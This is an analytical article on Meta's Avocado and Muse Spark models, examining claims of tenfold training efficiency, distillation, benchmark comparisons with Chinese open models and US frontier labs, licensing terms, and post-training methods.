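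Meta distilled Maverick from the larger Behemoth, training it to imitate Behemoth's predictions as well as to predict the actual text. Behemoth's prediction gives a probability for every possible next token, so Maverick could learn more from it than from the single token that followed. Epoch AI points out that researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute in such cases, which makes the smaller model look more efficient than it was.

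The omitted computation could be large. Running all 22 trillion of Maverick's tokens through Behemoth to get its predictions would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than five times as many as Maverick's own training. Meta avoided most of this by training the two models together and reusing the predictions Behemoth was already making for its own training. It ran extra passes through Behemoth only for data it added for Maverick.

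If Maverick's training compute included the compute for a full set of Behemoth's predictions, Avocado's gain over Maverick would rise from 10 to about 66 times. Including all of Behemoth's training would raise it to about 240 times. Both methods count too much compute, since Meta shared the predictions and wanted Behemoth for its own sake. But they show that the tenfold figure depends on leaving out the teacher model's compute, and that a different way of counting could easily close the gap between the two ratios.

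A fairer test would be how much more compute Maverick would have needed without a teacher. If it would have needed ten times as much, distillation fully explains a gap between ratios of 10 and 100. Distillation has reduced compute by that much before. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute. But DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, and Meta said only that distillation brought "substantial quality improvements" to Maverick. Distillation probably explains a good part of the gap, but nobody outside Meta can say whether it explains all of it.

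Another possibility is that the new recipe's advantage grows with scale. It would have to grow quickly, from 10-fold to 100-fold while compute rose 23-fold. One of the most important changes in the field was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, which nearly all current language models use. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, the gain from that change rose from 6.3-fold to 26-fold over a 30-fold increase in compute. The gains from improvements to transformers since 2017 barely changed with scale. A better transformer recipe is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap on its own.

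The remaining explanation is that Behemoth itself had problems, which would fit with Meta's decision not to release it. The hundredfold figure is probably better evidence of what went wrong in 2025 than of how good Avocado is.

### What could make the tenfold figure too high

Because scaling curves are flat, a small mistake in estimating error can greatly distort the estimate of compute. If α is 0.05 and Meta's curve underestimates the new recipe's error above the floor by 5 percent, the recipe looks about 2.7 times as efficient as it is. If α is 0.1, it looks 1.6 times as efficient as it is. Such a mistake is more likely the further Meta extended the curve beyond its small models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

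Meta compared whole training recipes, which avoids a common mistake. A lab that tests improvements one at a time and multiplies the gains will usually get too high a number, because the improvements overlap. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the combined recipe achieved only 7.9x. By April, Meta had also trained the full-sized model and could check its performance against the prediction, though the text of its post doesn't give the result.

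The measured gain also depends on the choice of test. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with combinations of public recipes and data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest scale, the NeoX recipe did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe on a set of mostly multiple-choice questions, but better at predicting text it had not seen. The memo's tenfold figure is for text tasks, and a different set of tasks could have given a fivefold or twentyfold gain.

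Data raises a harder problem, because better data can mean data that is more like the test. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's much older Llama 2. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on random web pages. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably win easily on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody uses as a test.

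This kind of progress is real if people want help with mathematics more than with old forum posts. But the gain can be larger on standard tests than on work that doesn't resemble them. If test questions have got into the training data, part of the gain comes from memorizing them.

Meta doesn't say how much of the improvement came from data and how much from architecture or optimization. The published evidence suggests that data accounted for much of it. Patel and Han found that better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual changes to the transformer improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. They estimated a gain of about a factor of two from switching to mixture-of-experts models, but Maverick was already one. Unless Meta discovered something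 unusual, changes in architecture alone are unlikely to have produced a tenfold gain within nine months.

Patel and Han also warn that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, and Maverick's used more than 200,000 times as many. If they are right, Meta may see larger gains from better data in its small models than it will get in the large models it has bought data centres to train. The argument that efficiency and computing power multiply each other holds only if the gain persists at the larger scale.

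### How much of it was catching up

Training gets more efficient every year, so Meta would have made some progress over Maverick just by keeping pace with the field. Maverick came out in April 2025, eight months before the memo.

The older standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. The 2025 paper on combined benchmarks estimated sixfold a year, but the results ranged from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama family was used to calculate the slope. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

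*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by Aaron Scher in December 2025, distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, which is closer to Meta's situation. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Catching up is easier because the follower knows the goal is possible and can often learn from the leader's methods or train on the leader's outputs. For models from 2023 to 2025, Scher estimated that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year using the median across capability levels, and about 60-fold using a weighted average.

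| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain over eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 2 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 3.3 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 times | 4.6 times |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 6 to 15 times |
| Patel and Han | Small-scale pretraining, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |

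Only the top of Scher's range implies a tenfold gain in eight months. But the gain may have taken longer than that, because Maverick's training data ends in August 2024 and parts of its recipe may have been much older than its release. Counted from August 2024, a tenfold gain is less than sixfold a year, which is about what Ho and colleagues found in 2025. Whether the gain is exceptional therefore depends on when Meta settled Maverick's design.

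A commenter on Scher's post argued that wasteful models, among them Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the result. The commenter withdrew the objection after Scher repeated the analysis without the two models the commenter had named and got 44 and 16 instead of 57 and 16. But the commenter had also suggested keeping one figure for catching up with Llama or Grok (xAI's model) and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. That distinction still seems right, and the memo's figure is of the first kind. Gundlach and colleagues give an extreme example of how the measured gain depends on the baseline, in which the same series of models improves by 63 percent a year against one baseline and not at all against another.

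A comparison with a rival is therefore more useful than one with Maverick. Meta made such a comparison in April, when it said the new recipe also made Muse Spark "significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison." The words "available for comparison" exclude the unpublished base models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta didn't name the models it compared or quantify the advantage in the text.

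Magic puts Muse Spark at 3.3 times the efficiency of Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, only three months after Maverick. If Muse Spark is ten times as efficient as Maverick, then Kimi K2 was already about three times as efficient as Maverick. On this evidence, Meta gained a factor of about three by catching up with a model that anyone could download, and another factor of about three by improving on it.

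The second half of the gain is respectable. Efficiency rose 3.3 times in the five months between Kimi K2 and the end of Avocado's pretraining, or nine months if counted to Avocado's release. That is a rate of about 5 to 18 times a year, a range that includes Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for the field. Moonshot improved too. Magic estimates that Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2.

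These figures are approximate. Muse Spark isn't among the open base models Magic lists as tested, so Magic probably derived its number from something Meta published, and the two ratios may be based on different texts or tests. Magic also has an interest in the comparison, since it says its own newest recipe is 58 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which would make it nearly 18 times as efficient as Muse Spark. Either tenfold gains are more common than they sound, or this kind of measurement easily produces large numbers.

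### Cheaper training and cheaper answers

The memo's efficiency claim was about training, although The Decoder's statement that Avocado "uses computing power far more efficiently" could reasonably be read to mean that each answer costs Meta a tenth of what it used to. The cost of an answer depends mainly on how many active parameters the model has and how many tokens it produces, including any reasoning before the reply. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, regardless of how efficiently the developer trained the model.

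The two kinds of efficiency often conflict. A lab can use extra compute to train a small model for longer, because a small model needs less compute each time it runs. Patel and Han say that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as would minimize training compute. Maverick saw about 1,300 tokens for each active parameter, while Behemoth saw about 100. Some of Maverick's apparent waste was therefore deliberate, though probably not much. A larger model trained on less data could have reached the same error with about 60 percent of Maverick's compute, going by constants that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 for models without experts, which would explain less than a factor of two of the tenfold gain.

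Reasoning also complicates the comparison, because Maverick answered directly, whereas Muse Spark can work through a problem first, which takes more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold gain in pretraining compute, but made answers much more expensive to produce. Meta tried to limit that expense by penalising long reasoning during reinforcement learning. According to Meta's April post, on some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again.

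Muse Spark may well be cheap to run. Meta called it "small and fast by design", according to Kahn's (2026) *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. The best public evidence is about a later version. The Batch's *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26 per task on the Intelligence Index, a collection of tests run by Artificial Analysis. Among models that scored at least as well, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was cheaper, at $0.21. These amounts depend partly on what each company chooses to charge, and Meta can afford to charge little while trying to win customers.

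## Whether Avocado beat the best open models

Outsiders have not been able to directly check Fu's claim that Avocado outperformed the leading open base models. Anyone can download and test most of those models, but Meta did not release Avocado's base model, and the published accounts of Fu's memo don't name the models or tests behind her claim. Outsiders have had to rely on scores for the finished model, which came out in April 2026, and on a later version whose weights Meta released in October.

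### How researchers compare base models

The best-known test is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-choice questions on 57 school and university subjects. Testers usually show the model five solved questions before each new one, a method called five-shot. They then count the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing scores about 25 percent. In mathematics tests, the solved examples include the working, the model writes out its own solution, and a program checks the final answer.

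Small choices in this procedure can change the score a lot. In 2023 Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, compared several programs for running MMLU. The largest of Meta's original Llama models scored 63.7 percent with one and 48.8 percent with another. The second program compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together, instead of the letters alone.

Newer models have the same problem. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question, DeepSeek reported 64.4 percent for its V3 base model, while Moonshot got 60.6 for the same model and Alibaba got 59.8. The labs could get different scores without cheating, because each naturally develops its prompts on its own model and then uses them to test the others. The 4.6-point spread for this one model is larger than the one-point gap between Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each as measured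 by its own developer. If Avocado led by only a few points in Meta's tests, that lead might have disappeared in another lab's tests.

Test questions can also leak into the training data, because people post them on the web. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, the company Wang then ran, wrote new arithmetic word problems to match a popular test, and found that some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new ones. According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. Meta denied it. Leaks matter more for a claim like Fu's than for one about a released model, because nobody outside Meta can test Avocado on new questions.

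The other common method is to measure prediction error per byte, as Magic does, on text the model has not seen. For a text of N bytes, the result is

bits per byte = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Lower is better. With this method there is no prompt to argue about, and a tester can use text written after the training ended, which rules out leaks. The result does depend on the choice of text, since a model trained heavily on code will do better on code than on novels. It is also only useful for comparing base models with each other, because post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

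### The competition in January 2026

When Fu wrote her memo on 20 January 2026, the strongest open base models came from China. The scores below are the developers' own, and Maverick is included for comparison. MATH is a set of competition math problems.

| Base model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 87.8 | 70.2 |
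| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 87.8 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 87.1 | 61.6 |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 86.1 | 61.0 |
| Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 85.5 | 61.2 |

Alibaba published scores for the largest Qwen3 base model but released base weights only for smaller ones. By August 2025, DeepSeek had trained its base model further for a version called V3.1.

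On MMLU, even Maverick is only 2.3 points behind the leaders, so a new model could beat all of these without being much better than any of them. MATH separates them more clearly, but training on synthetic mathematics can raise that score without improving much else.

The open models Fu called "leading" may have been overtaken by the time The Information reported the memo. In early January, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 led the finished open models on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 42. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 a week after Fu's memo, and it scored 47. In February, Z.ai's next model took the lead with 50, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. None of these scores are for base models, however.

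Muse Spark scored 52 on the same index in April. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranks only three models above it, all closed, so at its release it led every open-weight model on that index. SemiAnalysis conceded in July that Muse Spark trailed the best open models on most benchmarks. Both can be true, since a model can lead on average while losing many of the individual tests, and Muse Spark was weak at coding.

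This is good evidence that Meta had built a competitive model, but only indirect evidence about its base, because the score doesn't show how much the post-training contributed. Magic's estimate that Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2 bears more directly on the base. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 3.3 times the efficiency, Meta could have matched it with about 9 × 10²³, less than half of what it used for Maverick. It would be strange if the new lab's first big training run had been smaller than that. But the estimate isn't much of an independent check if it rests on Meta's own figures.

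Fu's claim was probably true of the open base models that existed when she made it. The models Avocado had to beat were six months to a year old, and Meta had more chips than any of their makers. The size of the lead remains unknown, as does whether it held outside the tests Meta chose.

### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026) reports that each layer contains 256 sub-networks called experts, eight of which process each token. The model accepts up to a million tokens of text, images, audio and video at once.

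The open model is Muse Spark 1.2, though its name doesn't make that clear. Meta's engineers identify it in the title of *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), published by PyTorch, the programming framework that Meta created and most AI researchers use. Meta had by then released four versions, numbered 1.0 (Avocado) to 1.3, and some observers mistook the open model for a version 1.3 damaged by safety training because it came out after 1.3. The open model is version 1.2, from August, with additional safety training, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point.

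Its relation to Avocado's base is less certain. PyTorch says the open model has the same base as version 1.3, but does not mention 1.0. Meta released version 1.2 only four months after 1.0, which is little time to pretrain and finish a new large model, so they seem likely to share a base, perhaps with some further training. Developers routinely extend the context window after pretraining, so the larger window is not evidence against a shared base. Stronger evidence against it is that Meta called the April model "small and fast by design", which would be an odd description of a model with 816 billion parameters, though less odd if Meta was thinking of the much larger models it planned to build next.

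If the base is the same, the 42 billion active parameters allow a rough estimate of the computation used to train Avocado. The number of training tokens is a guess, but with 20 to 40 trillion, roughly the range for the released Llama 4 models, training would have taken 5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations, about two to five times as many as for Maverick.

The published training details are mostly about post-training. Meta trained the model on what it calls real developer workflows, such as changes across many files and long debugging sessions. Meta also trained the model to browse the web over long tasks, operate a computer and divide work among copies of itself. The model card, which Lambert quotes, recommends running it with extra guardrails suited to the use.

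Even with this release, nobody can repeat Fu's comparison. Owen lists two sets of weights, a full-precision version of about 1.5 terabytes and a compressed one, but no base model. Both are reasoning models, and users can't turn the reasoning off. Testing either one on MMLU with five solved examples would measure Meta's post-training along with its pretraining.

Post-training can make a large difference. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports scores of 43, 51 and 54 for versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. If all three have the same base, Meta added 11 points after pretraining. By comparison, only three points separated version 1.2 from Kimi K3, then the best open model.

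### Scores against the Chinese models

Artificial Analysis tested the open model at release. By October, scores on its index were much lower for all models (Kimi K3 fell from 57 in August to 44), evidently because the index had become harder, so the figures below can be compared only with each other.

| Model | Developer | Index score, mid-October 2026 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 46 | – |
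| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 45 | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 44 | $2.00 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 41 | – |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 39 | $0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39 | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 26 | – |

The costs come from Aleinikov's *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (2026), and the scores for MiMo, Ling and DeepSeek come from 智东西's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026). Meta's model was cheap to run mainly because it generated about half as many tokens as GLM 5.3, at nearly the same price per token. For a company that runs thousands of tasks a day, the lower cost could matter more than six points on an index.

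The Chinese models ahead of Meta's were already two or three months old when it was released. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai had released GLM 5.3 in August. Eight days after Meta's release, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis expected to lead the open-weight models.

The results in Meta's own table are more mixed. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model beat every rival Meta listed on MCP-Atlas, scoring 89.2 on this test of working out which of 220 software tools to use. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, it scored 76.4, behind Kimi K3 (85), GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8.

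Meta tested its competitors' models with its own software, and Aleinikov points out that Z.ai and Moonshot both report higher Terminal-Bench scores for their models than Meta does. Five-shot tests of base models have the same problem, but in this case outsiders can download all the models and check the scores.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims only that the model is the best American open model. According to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), Meta also said the model rivals the leading Chinese models and outperforms them in some cases, which Meta's own table supports.

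The American claim was easily true. On the day of the release, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the leading US open-weight model, with a score of 26. Muse Spark Open narrowed the gap between American models and the leader from 20 points to seven. Lambert, who follows open models closely, estimates that the gap shrank by roughly half and says American open models have gone from largely irrelevant for users who need the best performance to "behind but relevant".

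None of this disproves the January memo, because Fu compared Avocado with the open models of 2025, not those released the following summer. But such a lead can disappear quickly. Even if Avocado was ahead in January, Meta's open release was behind several Chinese models nine months later, after two rounds of improvement.

### How open Meta has been

For most of the Llama years, Meta released the weights of its main language models for download under its own licence, which required the largest technology companies to ask permission. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were better for developers and for Meta. In July 2025, after releasing Llama 4, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open.

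Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Avocado might be a closed model, and it was. Muse Spark was the first Meta model that Artificial Analysis recorded as not open-weight. *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

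The first of these was Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. It has about 30 billion parameters, all active for every token. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as distilled from Muse Spark for use on consumer hardware. Compressed, it needs about 18 gigabytes of memory, so it runs on a good gaming graphics card.

Glimmer scored 35 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), compared with 14 for Maverick. Its score was within a point of that of Kimi K2.5, the trillion-parameter model that had led the open models at the end of January. Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which is slightly smaller than Glimmer, scored 38. Glimmer was better than Qwen3.6 at using software tools but worse at realistic office work. When Glimmer didn't know an answer, it usually made one up.

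Glimmer was also Meta's first release under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people do almost anything with a model, including selling it. Meta released the much stronger Muse Spark Open under a new licence of its own, with more conditions. Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and Riley reports that the licence bans military and critical-infrastructure uses. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, and Lambert thinks this leaves it unclear whether developers can safely use them to train other models.

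Sources disagree about the commercial limit. Riley says a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Lambert says the threshold is $20 million a month and applies to any company that deploys the model. Aleinikov agrees with Riley that the limit applies to companies selling access to the model, and describes a similar threshold for Kimi K3. GLM 5.3's licence imposes almost no conditions on companies with less than $10 billion in revenue.

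Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms, as almost no one complied with the similar labelling rule for Llama, and thinks Meta will pursue only egregious violations. Even so, a cautious company choosing between the two has both a legal and a technical reason to prefer the Chinese model.

Wang says Meta will usually not open its most powerful models, for reasons of both safety and capability, but plans to keep releasing good ones, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026). His reason for continuing the releases is that most of the world's AI will run on open models, and these should come from the United States. When Meta released the weights of version 1.2, its customers already had version 1.3, and Meta had launched the stronger, closed Muse Wonder a few days earlier.

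## Whether the finished model caught up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Zuckerberg had rebuilt Meta's AI programme to match OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rather than to beat open models. How Meta compares with those three companies depends at least as much on its work on Avocado after pretraining as on the qualities Fu praised in January.

### What Meta did after pretraining

Meta began with reinforcement learning and tracked progress with two measures. Pass@1 is how often a single attempt at a task succeeds, and pass@16 is how often at least one of 16 attempts does. Both rose roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of training steps:

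pass rate ≈ a + b × log(steps)

To illustrate with invented numbers, if going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds five points, adding another five means going from 1,000 to 10,000. The improvement is predictable, but each equal gain takes more steps than the last.

Pass@16 is there to catch a known side effect of reinforcement learning. A model can become more reliable by repeating whatever kind of answer has worked before, and in the process stop finding other kinds. If p is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, and attempts are independent, then for that task

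pass@16 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

Muse Spark's pass@1 (the share of tasks solved in one attempt) and pass@16 (the share solved at least once in 16 attempts) both rose during training. Meta concluded that training had made the model more reliable without narrowing its reasoning. The gap between the two measures indicates how much a model can still gain, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that sometimes happen. A model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest scores 50 percent on both. A model with an even chance at every task also has a pass@1 of 50 percent, but its pass@16 is almost 100 percent, so it has far more left to gain from training.

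Those curves are for tasks in the training data. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not trained on, so it was not just memorizing answers. How much this proves depends on how different those tasks were from the training tasks, which Meta doesn't specify.

During this training Meta also penalized long reasoning, to keep answers cheap. It hasn't published its exact formula, but a simple version would be

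reward = (1 if correct, 0 if not) − λ × tokens

where λ is the price put on each token. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, this produced the sequence of longer, shorter and again longer reasoning that Meta called "thought compression". A plausible reason for the turn is that when a model still gets many answers wrong, correctness accounts for most of the difference in reward between attempts. Once it gets most of them right, length is the main difference left.

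The penalty seems to have worked. Muse Spark used 58 million output tokens when Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 used 120 million and Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million.

Meta also built a mode called Contemplating, which uses several agents to solve hard problems. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the system generates solutions, improves them over several rounds, and combines the results into a final answer. Because the agents work at the same time, the user waits about as long as for one agent that thinks at length, but Meta has to pay for the computation of all of them. OpenAI and Google had similar modes, called GPT Pro and Gemini Deep Think.

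Running agents in parallel helps with some tasks more than others. In Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), Contemplating mode scored about two to six points higher than ordinary Muse Spark on five of six biology and chemistry tests, and about two points lower on the sixth.

### The delay reported in March

In March 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta had delayed Avocado's release from the middle of that month to May at the earliest. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* summarizes the report, which cited three people familiar with the matter. In internal tests, Avocado had beaten Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5 but could not match Gemini 3.0. It was behind the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in logical reasoning, programming and writing.

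Google released Gemini 2.5 in the spring of 2025 and Gemini 3.0 that November. If the report was right, Avocado was between four months and a year behind Google.

Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini but had made no decision. They may have doubted that their own model would soon match Google's, though large companies discuss many options they never take up.

The report and the January memo could both be accurate, even though they seem to conflict. Fu's list of strengths did not include reasoning or programming, which depend on post-training that Meta had not yet completed. Bosworth had warned about this in Davos. The memo did not show that Meta was about to catch up.

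Meta then released the model on 8 April, about three weeks later than planned but well before May, so the Times report was wrong about the date. The people who spoke to the Times may have been too pessimistic about the schedule, or Meta may have decided to release the model with its weaknesses and fix them later. Meta acknowledged in its launch post that Muse Spark had "performance gaps" in coding, as the Times had reported, and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own.

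### Muse Spark's results at launch

Artificial Analysis, which Meta had given early access, ranked Muse Spark fourth on its index. That apparently put it ahead of the older Gemini 3.0, which Avocado had failed to match in Meta's internal tests. Either the last weeks of post-training improved the model a lot, or the internal tests were more difficult for it than the public ones.

The table below includes the index and three well-known tests. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very difficult questions on many academic subjects. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether a model can complete tasks at a computer's command line. The index scores come from *Life After Llama*, the Humanity's Last Exam scores (with tools) from the tracking site AI Stats, and the other two tests' scores from LLM Stats' *Model Comparison*.

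| Test | Conditions | Who measured Muse Spark | Muse Spark | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | One agent | Artificial Analysis | 52 | GPT-5.4 57, Gemini 3.1 Pro 57, Claude Opus 4.6 53 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | One agent, no tools | Artificial Analysis | 39.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.7%, GPT-5.4 41.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Parallel agents, with tools | Meta | 58.4% | GPT-5.4 Pro 58.7% |
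| ARC-AGI-2 | Public puzzles, two attempts each | Meta | 42.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 68.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | One agent with a command-line tool | Meta | 59.0% | Claude Opus 4.6 65.4% |

Muse Spark's third score on Humanity's Last Exam was 50.2 percent, in its extended thinking mode without tools. The Decoder notes that this beat both Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The model's score on the exam therefore ranged from about 40 to 58 percent depending on the test conditions, which comparison sites don't always make clear. LLM Stats counts the exam as a win for Muse Spark over Claude Opus 4.6, by 58.4 to 53.1 percent, but its summary doesn't mention that Meta used parallel agents.

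The tools included a web browser. To stop the model from looking up the answers, Meta blocked four sites where people share test questions and results. Questions from a famous test tend to spread to other sites too, so the scores without tools are more reliable evidence of what the model could work out for itself.

Muse Spark's strongest results were on images and health. Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all the models it had tested on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about pictures and diagrams. *Life After Llama* reports that in Meta's own tests the model scored 42.8 percent on difficult medical conversations, compared with 40.1 percent for GPT-5.4. More than 1,000 physicians had helped Meta prepare the health training data.

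The puzzles were its worst result. A deficit of 26 points to Claude Opus 4.6 is hard to explain by differences in procedure, and it fits the Times's report of weak logical reasoning. Muse Spark was also well behind in practical work. On GDPval-AA, where Artificial Analysis compares models' work on realistic office tasks, it scored 1,427 and GPT-5.4 scored 1,676. These are Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and a model that trails by D points should win a share of the comparisons equal to

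1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

With D = 249, Muse Spark would win about one comparison in five.

On the whole, Meta reported these results fairly, which matters given what happened with Llama 4. For most tests, it gave each rival the better of the developer's published score and the score Meta got itself. Meta reported 80.4 percent on MMMU-Pro, and Artificial Analysis independently got 80.5.

DeepSearchQA, a test in which a model has to find lists of answers on the web, is weaker evidence that Meta caught up. Meta's results put Muse Spark narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, by 74.8 to 73.7, but LLM Stats lists Opus 4.6 at 91.3. The most likely reason for the difference is that Meta ran every model with a search engine it had chosen itself. Meta warns in its methodology document that its set-up may not get the best out of other companies' models, and the set-up seems to have determined which model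 came out ahead on this test.

At its release, Muse Spark was close to the leaders in answering hard questions but clearly behind them in programming and office work. AI Stats lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as released on 7 April, the day before Muse Spark, with a score of 64.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The Decoder wrote that Meta had caught up on paper, but that the gap could persist because Anthropic had already set a higher standard.

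### Versions 1.1 to 1.3

Meta released three more versions of Muse Spark by early September. Artificial Analysis tested all of them but kept revising its index, so each version's gap to the leader on the same date is more informative than its score. Even those gaps aren't fully comparable across revisions, because changing the tests also changes the size of a point.

| Date (2026) | Meta's best model | Score | Highest score | Gap |
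|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 5 |
| 10 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 9 |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 (Claude Opus 5) | 7 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 62 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4 |
| September, after a revision | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 48 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra) | 5 |
| 13 October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 2 |

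Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports Meta's claim that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That claim depended partly on which products Meta chose to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) scores the model level with GPT-5.4, which was four months old, and nine points behind Claude Fable 5.

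The new version was still a big improvement on the April model. Its score rose from 40 to 45 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, within a point of Claude Opus 4.8, and from 59 to 71 on a combined measure of coding. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that it also led MCP Atlas, a tool-use ranking. Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, runs that ranking. Meta told developers that the gains were mostly in coding, perception and tasks that the model completes by itself. Artificial Analysis agreed about coding, but found that the model still trailed the leaders in office tasks.

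By July the index had become harder. Muse Spark's score had dropped from 52 to 43 and GPT-5.4's from 57 to 51, so the gap between them had grown from five points to eight, although neither model had changed. Muse Spark's fourth place in April was therefore partly due to which tests the index contained at the time.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in September, when Artificial Analysis replaced its command-line test with a harder one and added a test of office automation with private questions, which no lab can train on. Before the change, version 1.3 had been level with Claude Fable 5 and one point behind Claude Opus 5. Afterwards it was two points behind Fable 5 and three behind Opus 5. A model tuned to the old tests would be expected to lose ground whenever the tests change, but two points is too little to prove that this happened here. In August, by contrast, version 1.2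 gained 2.7 points, more than any other model, when Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a more capable model for marking answers. The old marking had apparently been unfair to it.

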